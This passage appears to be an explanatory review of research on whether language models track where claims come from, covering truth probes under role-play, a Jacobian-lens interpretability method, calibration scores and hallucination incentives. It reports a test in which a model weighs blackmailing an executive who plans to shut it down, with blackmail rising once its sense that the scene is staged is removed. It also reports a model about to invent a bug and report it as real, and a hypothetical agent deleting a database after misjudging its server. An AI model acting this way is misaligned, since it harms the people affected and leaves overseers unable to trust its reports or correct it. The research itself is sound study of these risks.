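Judging by the published prompts, each pair takes roughly 60 tokens and each later question about 40. Twenty pairs and twenty questions would take about 2,000 tokens plus the instructions, which fits comfortably within the 4,096-token limit. Feedback adds at least 100 tokens to each message, which would bring the 10-pair version close to the limit and push the 20-pair version past 6,000 tokens, so the model would lose the early pairs before the test ended.

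The results without feedback are therefore probably sound, since the models most likely had the whole transcript in context. The effect of list length under feedback is more doubtful. Doubling the list made no clear difference to accuracy on supplied words without feedback, but with feedback it lowered the odds of a right answer by about a fifth. Losing the early pairs would produce this pattern, but a longer text might also be more distracting. Feedback also multiplied the odds of a copying failure by 3.7. Lost messages probably did not cause that increase, because the word to copy is always in the latest message.

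### Why a model can fail with the transcript in view

Most of the models, then, seem to have failed even though the transcript contained the evidence they needed. The layout of the test may explain some of these failures. In the delayed version, the model has to find the right pair, go back to the user's message and check whether the second word was there or blank. Its own reply doesn't help, because the model wrote the second word in the same form whether it copied the word or invented it. The migration agent had the same difficulty with its notes.

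Models do seem to keep track of who wrote a message. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) tested six models on several tasks, including a game in which the model has to reply "Go ahead" if a certain message is its own and make a guess if the message is the user's. Nobody asks the model who wrote it. The experimenters took a message the model had written and changed a few of the model's activations, eight values in each layer for most models, to what they would have been if the same text had been a user's message. They also did the reverse. The text stayed the same, but when the model's role in the game changed, it changed only in the direction they had predicted.

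These results are compatible with the word-pair failures. A mark on each message identifies who wrote the message, but the word-pair question is about where a word inside it came from. A model that used only the mark on its own reply would correctly conclude that it had written every second word, but it still wouldn't know where those words came from.

Models have more trouble telling whose content is whose when it arrives without a transcript. *Mine or Yours?* (2026) tests this by inserting one model's internal memory directly into another's, with each model assigned its own priority. After one adjustment, the receiving model, a version of Qwen, correctly gave its own priority in 95.0% of answers but still couldn't reliably identify its partner's. When asked whether it contained another participant's memory, it said yes in 96.1% of answers when it did and 1.1% when nothing had been added.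 However, it responded in much the same way to a copy of its own memory. Both models tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 at telling a foreign memory from a copy of their own, where 0.5 is chance. The models could apparently detect that something had been added, but not whose it was.

### Recognising text that has lost its labels

When someone pastes a model's words into a document, the speaker labels are lost and the model has to recognise its own writing some other way. One possible cue is predictability, since a model's own text tends to be predictable to it. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) uses predictability as the baseline for a classifier that reads the model's activations, and tests the classifier on machine and human summaries of 8,192 news articles. People also write predictable text, which weakens the cue.

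Research on whether models can recognise their own writing when asked has produced mixed results, some of which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews. Panickssery and colleagues found that models had some ability to recognise their own output, and that this ability correlated with a preference for it. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent self-recognition. Their models chose the answer they rated best, regardless of who had written it. The two findings may be related, because a model that prefers its own answers and always picks the one it rates best will seem to recognise its own writing.

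In *Know Thyself?* (2025), each of ten models judged whether it had written a given text. If one text in ten was the model's own, always answering "no" would be right about 90% of the time, and most of the models scored below that. The models rarely said yes, and when they had to name which of the ten had written a text, they did little better than chance. A model that almost never says yes may be unable to recognise its own writing, or may just have a habit of saying no.

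Ackerman and colleagues found some evidence that habit plays a part in whether models recognise their own text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that, in their tests, the version of Llama 3 8B trained to follow instructions recognised its own text across a range of tasks, while the base version did poorly. They also found a direction in the model's activations that they could use to make it claim or disclaim the same text.

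Even if the migration agent could recognize its own writing perfectly, that would solve only part of the problem. The agent wrote both "backup failed" and "the log showed a success", but only one of them describes something it observed.

### Taking the real for the simulated

People and models can also mistake outside material for their own. Perky's volunteers mistook real pictures for their own imagery. In the chained word-pair test, Gemma 3 12B correctly copied 129 supplied words but wrongly attributed 60 of them to itself. If a system mistakes outside evidence for its own invention, it may ignore a fact it should act on.

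An agent could make this mistake about its whole surroundings. Suppose the migration agent wrongly concludes that the company's server is a practice copy, and so deletes the old database without waiting for a backup. Speaker labels wouldn't prevent this, since replies from real and simulated servers both arrive as tool output. The agent would have to rely on clues such as the machine's name or how realistic the files looked.

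The agent's past experience could also mislead it. Suppose nine out of ten servers it has dealt with were simulated, and the clues it now sees are three times as likely on a real server as on a simulated one. The odds that the server is simulated start at 9 to 1 and fall to 9 to 3, so the agent should still think there is only a 25% chance that the server is real. Even if that estimate is perfectly calibrated, it would be reckless to act as though the server is simulated, because the company may lose its data if the server is real. The agent should make a backup, which would only waste some time if the server turned out to be simulated.

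## How a language model represents a claim as true, in role and out of it

All of the migration agent's clues about its server were in the text it read. A monitor that can also read a model's activations might be able to use them to check whether the model represents a claim as true. If the activations for "backup failed" differed depending on whether the agent supposed it or believed it, the monitor could tell the two apart without a label in the notes.

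### Building a truth probe

A truth probe starts from short statements that somebody has labelled, such as "Paris is the capital city of France" (true) and "Paris is the capital city of Germany" (false). The experimenter runs the model on each statement and records the activations in one layer at the last token, by which point the model has read the whole statement. In a large model these activations are a list, x, of several thousand numbers. A logistic classifier then learns a weight for each number and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

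P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each activation multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. A penalty on large weights makes the classifier less likely to fit patterns that appear in the training sample only by chance.

For example, suppose a layer has only two activations and training produces w = (2, −2) and b = 0.

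| Statement | First activation | Second activation | w·x + b | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| True | 4 | 3 | 2 | 88% |
| False | 1 | 2 | −2 | 12% |
| False | 3 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| New, unlabelled | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 73% |

Neither activation alone can separate the true statements from the false ones. The first is 2 or 4 for the true statements and 1 or 3 for the false ones, so no cut-off works. The difference between the two activations does separate them. On a graph, the weights form an arrow pointing down and to the right, and a statement's score depends on how far along the arrow it lies. Researchers call such an arrow a truth direction.

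Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported in *The geometry of truth* that large language models represent truth as a roughly linear direction in their activations. Burns and colleagues (2022) had already proposed a way to find such directions without labels, by searching for one that gives consistent answers to yes-or-no questions. Li and colleagues (2023) found that pushing activations along a truth direction could make a model more truthful. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data.

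### What else the direction might track

A classifier learns whatever separates its examples. If the true statements in the table were also the more familiar ones, the arrow might be a direction for familiarity. The probe would then give a high score to the familiar but false claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Levinstein and Herrmann's *Still no lie detector for language models* (2024) on how probes fail to identify what a model believes. Other critics have suggested that probes track how likely a statement is to appear in text, or how coherent it is. According to Lampinen and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues showed in artificial settings that a model can develop a truth direction simply because true statements tend to appear near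 other true statements, and false near false. This makes coherence a plausible candidate, since such a direction might partly reflect whether a claim fits the text around it. It would then be unreliable in a long piece of fiction.

Probes also work on kinds of statement that were absent from their training data. Since most true statements are also familiar and coherent, this is evidence that probes detect truth only if the new statements separate truth from familiarity and coherence. Li's steering result suggests that models use the direction when they produce answers, but a model could use a direction for coherence in the same way, and steering along it could make the answers more truthful as a side effect.

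Old scientific errors make a better test because they are false but were once widely printed and fitted well with people's other beliefs.

### Darwin and the aether

Sturgeon and colleagues used such errors to find out what happens when a model plays someone who believed them. They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Thucydides and Richard Nixon, and five types of person, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each of the 15 personas, a language model wrote 120 period beliefs, which are false claims that the persona would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". It also wrote 120 matched falsehoods, which are false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected.

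A model that represents claims only by whether they are true today should represent Darwin's period beliefs and the matched falsehoods alike. One that has taken on Darwin's beliefs should shift its representation of his period beliefs towards "true" without changing how it represents the matched falsehoods.

The truth probe hardly distinguished period beliefs from matched falsehoods. They averaged −1.10 and −0.97, compared with +0.41 for claims that people accepted then and still accept. A separate classifier could tell the first two groups apart 95.2% of the time, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The activations therefore contained information about what the persona would endorse, and the truth probe made almost no use of it. The similar scores count somewhat against the idea that the probe measures how often a claim appears in print, since physics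 books discussed the aether for decades and did not discuss the matched falsehoods. But modern books mostly mention the aether to say that it doesn't exist, so the test isn't clean.

The experimenters changed the models in five ways. Four of them produced a persona.

- Prompting: the instructions describe the character, the period, the way the character speaks and what the character could have known.
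- Examples in context: the model reads up to 32 first-person questions and answers about the character's life, which never give the name.
- Persona finetuning: the model trains further on answers written in character.
- Character training: the experimenters write a short description of the character's voice and worldview, and another model answers questions in line with it. The trained model learns to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones, then trains on descriptions of itself written as the character.

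The fifth is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful material, in this case bad medical advice, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. After this training, Llama 3.3 70B, the main model in the study, gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none. Emergent misalignment involves no historical persona such as Darwin, so Sturgeon and colleagues tested these models on other false claims in 13 categories, from atrocity denial to ordinary geography.

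The model identified itself as the character every time under prompting, 98.4% of the time after persona finetuning, and only about 50% of the time with 32 examples in context. A weak effect with in-context examples could therefore simply mean that the model had not adopted the role.

### How deep the training goes

To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the probe so that 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. The table gives the shifts for Llama 3.3 70B, along with its results when they challenged it and asked follow-up questions:

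| Training | Probe shift | What the shift measures | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | Rise in period beliefs | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | Rise in period beliefs relative to matched falsehoods | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | Rise in claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible | 56% | 82% |

The ranking is less secure than it looks, because the three shifts don't measure the same thing and the figure for character training comes from layer 30. In a separate check, Sturgeon and colleagues found that probes trained on plain text did no better than chance on text in chat format at layers 24 to 30 of Llama. At layer 56, the probes scored a true statement above a false one in 92% of pairs. At that layer, character training raised the scores of period beliefs by 0.20 relative to matched falsehoods,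 and persona finetuning lowered them by 0.03. The contrast between those two methods is therefore clearer at layer 56, where the probes work better.

After persona finetuning, the model stood by 65% of claims that were true both in the persona's time and now, 14% of period beliefs and 0.5% of matched falsehoods. It often withdrew a period belief without leaving the role. When playing Darwin, for example, it could give up the aether and still talk like Darwin. This looks much like pretence in Leslie's sense, where the child talks about the tea but still takes the cup to be empty. Character training went further, as the model defended the character's errors and also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

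The behaviour of the misaligned models is harder to interpret. They stood by false claims at high rates in every category, including ordinary factual claims, for which the probe's reading had barely changed (+0.01). Some of the 56% may therefore reflect a general reluctance to back down rather than a change in what the model represents as true. But reluctance can't be the full explanation, because the same model stood by only 35% of the true statements it had made.

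The amount of training does not explain the difference between persona finetuning and emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, using the recipe for the misaligned model. The probe score for her period beliefs rose by 0.17, but the model defended only 3.3% of them. With the same amount of training, the misaligned model's score shifted by 0.44, and it defended 46% of its claims. The probe score can evidently change moderately while the model's behaviour shows almost no commitment to the claims.

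Probe scores are somewhat related to behaviour in individual cases. Among period beliefs after persona finetuning, the model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. Plausible claims might both score higher and be easier to defend, so Sturgeon and colleagues repeated the analysis using the change in each claim's score during training, and most of the relationship remained. This is probably their best answer to the critics, but the correlation is weak (0.21), and it also comes from layer 30.

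### Opposite day

Lampinen and colleagues began by telling Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth. They then gave it two example questions with wrong answers. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%.

Their probe worked differently from Sturgeon's. They put a yes-or-no question to the model, supplied each answer in turn as if the model had given it, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". If φ is the probe's score before it becomes a probability, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other answer, then the factuality margin is:

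margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

The sum runs over all the questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" the answer "No" scores 2 and "Yes" scores −1. This question adds 3 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 1, the question adds −2, and the probe ranks the false answer above the true one.

On opposite day, the margin turned negative for questions the probe had not seen in training. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspected they had found a direction for the answer that fit the situation, which is normally the factual one. So they retrained the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions to find a direction that would pick out the factual answer in both cases.

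The possibility of finding such a direction suggests that while the model is pretending and says "Yes, the Earth is larger than the sun", its activations can still carry the real answer, and that a monitor trained on examples of pretending could recover it.

### Chakras and consciousness

The improved probe became unreliable in longer role-plays. Lampinen and colleagues took a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious, and another in which a model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Other models had written the replies, but the experimenters replayed them to Gemma as its own and measured the margin at points along the way.

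The margin stayed about the same for general facts but became negative for questions on the topic of each conversation, meaning the false answer looked more factual than the true one. The model's own answers also changed.

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% (after either one) |

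The answers counted as "correct" for the consciousness questions include denials that the model has subjective experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. The same reversal occurred in the chakras conversation, where the questions were less ambiguous.

The margin also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the model took each part. When the experimenters extended the chakras conversation with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin for chakra questions recovered considerably but not completely. Lampinen and colleagues think these quick changes reflect the role the model is playing rather than a deeper change in its knowledge or beliefs.

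Stories presented openly as fiction changed the margin much less than the conversations did. After the model told a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions on that topic hardly changed. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a larger effect. In both cases the fiction was in the model's own turn, so having said something before isn't enough to reverse the margin, and the framing seems to matter too.

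That would be encouraging if an agent's suppositions were always as clearly marked as a short story's. A model that drifts into a role over several replies is harder to judge, and a truth probe could give false reassurance about it. The unsupervised method of Burns and colleagues did no better in these tests, and after a long conversation it often did worse than chance even on general facts.

The experiments cover only a few conversations. Gemma's 12-billion-parameter version showed a similar but weaker change, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues reproduced the opposite-day result with Qwen3 14B but could not test the other conversations on it because it answered too many of the questions wrong to begin with.

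### Why the studies seem to disagree

Sturgeon and colleagues call role-play shallow, while Lampinen and colleagues found that it could reverse a model's representation of the facts. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. In Sturgeon's experiments, even plainly true statements scored lower when the model was in role, so the experiments compare how far the scores fell for different kinds of statement. Period beliefs fell least with every method of inducing a persona. Both groups found that a role affects the claims that belong to it more than others, and they disagree mainly about the size of the effect.

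| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Token read | Last token of a statement in the user's turn | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
| Claims | Outdated beliefs about the world | The topic of the conversation, sometimes the model itself |
| Source of the role | A description, up to 32 biographical examples, or training | Several replies in which the model has already taken a position |
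| Probe training | Plain statements outside any chat | Questions in a chat, some on opposite day |
| Main models | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 27B |

The choice of token could matter because the activations at "Yes" may reflect whether that is the right answer for the character to give. A statement in the user's turn comes from someone else and calls for no particular reply. However, Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the statements into the model's turn, so who is speaking probably doesn't explain the difference by itself. Answering a question could still differ from making a bare statement.

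The probes are also an unlikely explanation. Training for Lampinen's probe included examples from a game of deliberately saying false things, which should have made the probe more robust, but its readings were the ones that reversed.

The questions may have differed in difficulty. Gemma already answered about 22% of the chakra questions wrong before any conversation, compared with 1% of the general ones, and uncertain answers may be easier to change. But Llama did not represent the period beliefs as firmly false either. On the rescaled probe, they scored about 0.38 before persona finetuning, more than a third of the way to "true". They had room to move, but scored only about 0.43 afterward.

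The conversation itself is the more likely cause. In Lampinen's conversations, the model has already argued for claims about consciousness and chakras over a series of replies, whereas a prompt that describes Darwin contains no earlier replies arguing for the aether. If a truth direction partly tracks coherence, a claim that fits what the model has just said should score higher. The weak effect of stories suggests that the score also depends on whether the model said those things in earnest or as fiction.

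One experiment could test most of this. It would use one model and one set of claims, such as Darwin's 19th-century beliefs, and create the role with three texts of equal length: a description of Darwin, a replayed conversation in which the model has already defended those beliefs as Darwin, and a story containing the same arguments. The experimenter would then read both tokens with both probes and challenge the model on each claim.

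If the conversation reverses the scores on both tokens and the description doesn't, then role-play can change how a model represents a claim as true, and Sturgeon's prompts were too weak to show it. If only the "Yes" and "No" scores reverse, they probably reflect the answer expected of the character. If nothing reverses, the difference lies in the subject matter or the models. The challenge matters because a model that doesn't defend the claim would still be closer to pretending than to believing, in the functional sense, even if its scores reversed. Lampinen's final exchange can't settle whether the model was closer to pretending or believing, because the experimenters supplied its self-criticism.

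### The Jacobian lens

A truth probe measures one property that the experimenter chose beforehand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Anthropic about its Claude models, introduces a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

Suppose that someone slightly changes the activations at one token in an intermediate layer, ℓ. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activations at that token and the ones after it. A Jacobian is a table of these effects, which gives the change in each final number for a small change in each earlier one. In any single text, the table also reflects how the model happens to be using the activation there. To remove such accidents, the researchers average over many positions in a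 thousand texts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the list of activations in layer ℓ at token t, and h_final,t′ is the list in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The lens multiplies the current activations by this average table and then applies the model's usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm rescales the numbers, W_U converts them into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a pattern of activations makes the model slightly more likely to output "spider" across many unrelated texts, "spider" ranks high whenever that pattern is strong.

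Each word has its own direction in the activations. The J-space consists of the states formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations.

The J-space is small, but it affects the model's answers. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs "8", and "spider" appears in the J-space although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the output changed to "6". Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated step like this, the swap produced the answer that matched the new pattern 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

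Other processing bypasses the J-space. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model was processing a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French but still continued it in fluent Spanish.

### Marks of imagining and role-play

Some words in the J-space describe what the model is doing rather than the topic. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange". It also showed "imagine", "imagery" and "thoughts", although the sentence mentioned none of them. Here the model represented the act of imagining as well as the thing imagined.

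A similar sign appeared when the researchers had the model play 40 characters, including a demon and a poet. The words "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high at the token that opens the model's turn, but not when it spoke as Claude. They were also absent from the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) interprets the words as the model privately noting that what follows isn't what it would normally say.

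The same words appeared in 12 conversations in which the assistant drifted out of character. The researchers replayed these conversations, written by another model, to Sonnet 4.5, much as Lampinen and colleagues replayed theirs to Gemma. Perhaps a model in the chakras conversation could represent false claims as factual while still representing the whole exchange as fictional. Anthropic has released code for the lens, so researchers could look for both signs in one open model during a single conversation.

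Representing a scene as artificial can also change what a model does. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and found material it could use to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. "Fake" and "fictional" appeared early in the J-space. When the researchers removed these and related patterns, the share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The model still usually refused on ethical grounds, but its recognition that the scene was staged had prevented some blackmail attempts.

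These findings are about a whole activity, turn or scene, and don't show that a model marks a particular claim as a supposition. When "orange" and "imagine" appear together, nothing in the list links one to the other. If the migration agent were supposing that the backup had failed while reading that the disk was full, a reader couldn't tell from a list containing "backup", "disk" and "suppose" which of the two it was supposing.

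The word "fake" is also ambiguous about the source of the falsehood. It appeared when Sonnet 4.5 recognised a staged scene, when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that somebody had fabricated, and when Claude Opus 4.6 was about to invent a software bug and report it as real. A monitor that relied only on this word could not distinguish outside deception from the model's own invention, which is the distinction that reality monitoring is supposed to make.

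A more direct test would give a model two claims in one text, such as "suppose the backup failed" and "the log says the disk is full". Researchers would look for activations at each claim that distinguish supposing from asserting, then swap them. If the model began to act as if the backup had failed and to treat the full disk as hypothetical, those activations would work much like Leslie's quotation marks. The search would have to extend beyond the J-space, because a model might separate suppositions from assertions automatically, just as it kept writing Spanish. The basic lens would also miss any concept that the model can't name in a single token.

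## What calibrated confidence does and does not reveal

A monitor can also ask a system how sure it is. If the migration agent reported 40% confidence in "backup failed" and 99% in "the disk is full", an operator might suspect that it had made up the claim about the backup. That suspicion is only as reliable as the agent's confidence, which researchers have measured in many ways. It also assumes that confidence depends on where a claim came from, which is a separate question from how reliable the confidence is.

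### Measuring calibration

The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bands by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |average confidence in band b − share right in band b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number. The Brier score looks at each answer separately. If p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

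Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A score of zero is perfect on both measures, and always giving 50% confidence produces a Brier score of 0.25. The table applies them to the earlier example of ten answers about the servers, seven of which were right. The pair score that measures sensitivity is usually called AUROC.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for every answer | 0 | (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21 | 0.5 |
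| 99% for the right answers, 90% for the wrong ones | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.277 | (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.243 | 1 |

The flat 70% does better on both error scores, despite its lower AUROC. The ECE also depends on the choice of bands. If 90% and 99% fell into the same band, the overconfident agent's ECE would be 0.263.

The Brier score has the useful property of rewarding honesty. If an answer has a chance q of being right, the expected score for stating p is:

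q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so a developer can use the score as a training reward. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports that Damani and colleagues did so with a method called RLCR, and that such training has so far covered single answers but not long tasks.

### Where the number comes from

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in four main ways:

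- Token probabilities: the model gives every possible next token a probability, and software reads off the ones for the answer. This works best when the answer is a single token, such as the letter B. A full sentence may have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase it.
- Stated percentages: the prompt asks the model for a number.
- Trained self-assessment: the developer trains the model to predict whether it will be right, using its record on past questions.
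- Agreement among samples: software asks the same question several times and checks whether the answers agree.

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these, leaving out trained self-assessment, on research tasks in which an agent searches the web over many steps. The confidence percentage the agent stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat token probabilities for all five models on all three benchmarks. Agreement among eight attempts, which takes eight times as much computation, did better only on a set of expert-level exam questions.

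### "Is this answer true?" and "Do I know this?"

Much of this work builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The largest model in the study had 52 billion parameters and is now mainly of historical interest. Its token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the model chose the new option too rarely. To choose "none of the above" correctly, a model has to judge whether each listed answer is wrong, not just compare them to find the best one.

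For open questions, they used two measures. For the first, P(True), the model answers a question, rereads its answer, and gives a probability that the answer is true. Without worked examples, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly stayed near 50%. With 20 examples, they were reasonably calibrated, and showing the model several of its other attempts at the same question also helped.

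P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, given only the question. The model answered each trivia question 30 times and was then trained to predict the fraction it got right, so 20 correct answers gave a target of two-thirds. On new trivia questions, its predictions were well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

The trivia-trained model's confidence estimates carried over unevenly to other tasks. On arithmetic, the model ranked questions very well (AUROC 0.928) but was poorly calibrated. On a story-completion task, its AUROC was only 0.606, and it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, resulting in a Brier score of 0.431. Training on that task as well lowered the Brier score to 0.108, so the model could learn to assess itself on story completion but had not learned to do so from trivia.

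P(IK) may also have measured question difficulty more than the model's own knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models trained on different text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was only about six percentage points higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right.

### Five answers grouped by meaning

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes semantic entropy, a method that measures how far repeated answers disagree in meaning. Suppose someone asks a model five times what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. The right answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the KRAS protein. KRAS G12D is a different mutant.

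1. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C."
2. "Its target is the G12C mutant of KRAS."
3. "KRAS G12C."
4. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D."
5. "The drug's target is KRAS G12D."

A second model checks pairs of answers and groups two together if each implies the other. Here it would put the first three answers in one group and the last two in another. If P(c) is the share of answers in group c, the entropy is:

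−Σ P(c) ln P(c) = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67

Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five with different meanings would score ln 5, or 1.61. A method that compared only the wording would give 1.61 here too, because no two sentences are identical. This simple version counts answers, while the full version also uses their token probabilities.

Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy and 0.698 for P(True). Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, and the grouping can go wrong. For example, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" because the full date implies the year but not the reverse.

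Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, and say that it does not help with consistent errors. If a model learned from its training data that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and says so all five times, the entropy is 0. The entropy is also 0 if the model makes the same mistake in reasoning every time.

An agent's notes could have the same effect. Once "backup failed" is in the migration agent's context, the agent would probably say on all five attempts that the backup failed, even if the note began as one guess among several.

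### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models produce confident errors partly because tests reward guessing.

In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes the model is calibrated in a special sense, which concerns the probabilities it gives to pieces of text and not any percentage it states. A model can avoid this minimum error rate by saying "I don't know" more often than its training text does. OpenAI's *why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, concludes that hallucinations are therefore not inevitable.

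Later training and testing could teach models to do that, but most tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a chance p of being right earns p points on average, so a model should always guess. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a mistake. The average score for answering becomes:

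p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The average score for an answer is positive only when its chance of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 75%, a mistake loses three points, and an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should say it doesn't know.

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the incentive on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The reported scores imply that abstaining in this way cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would therefore rank the version that abstained lower.

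The experiment also showed that the models were overconfident. When the prompt set the penalty for a mistake at three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the double-checking, which is worse than if they had never answered.

One reply is that many errors aren't guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that models also reproduce familiar human misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues accept this and list errors in the training data as a separate cause, so better scoring would not eliminate some confident falsehoods.

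Another problem, which the later paper concedes, is that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be. *I-CALM* (2026) puts the payoffs in the prompt when the model is in use, without changing any benchmark, but someone still has to choose those payoffs.

The evidence is also indirect. It shows that ordinary scoring makes a useful safeguard look bad, but it doesn't show that changing the scoring would produce better-calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model's probabilities are well calibrated before reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs over others, and less well calibrated afterwards. The chart doesn't show which rewards were responsible.

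Some of the damage may be easy to repair. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. Temperature divides the scores behind the token probabilities, so a temperature above 1 makes extreme probabilities milder. For example, a temperature of 2.5 changes probabilities of 99% and 1% to about 86% and 14%. The order of the options stays the same, so this corrects overconfidence without adding knowledge.

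### Familiar names

Models also have internal signals that affect whether they answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many simpler features, to find directions that indicate whether the model recognises a name, such as an athlete's or a film's. Pushing the activations along these directions could make the model refuse to answer questions about names it knew, or invent details about names it didn't.

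However, a model can recognise a name without knowing the answer to a question about it. It may have seen a minor athlete's name many times but never her birthday. If recognising the name suppresses "I don't know", the model will make up a date. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites research that traces some hallucinations to this kind of misfire.

Made-up names can trigger the same behaviour. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented microbe species names and let them answer "NA" if they didn't know the species. The models described the nonexistent species in about a third of responses, with rates from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for a small Llama model. A model that always answered "NA" would have scored perfectly on these names, so a low rate could reflect either caution or an ability to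 recognise invented names.

Nguyen and colleagues compared a model's scores for possible first tokens just before it answered. They subtracted the score of the most likely token that would begin an admission of ignorance from the score of the most likely token that would begin an answer. If this margin is positive, the model is about to answer. On one unanswerable question the margin was 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely as the token admitting ignorance.

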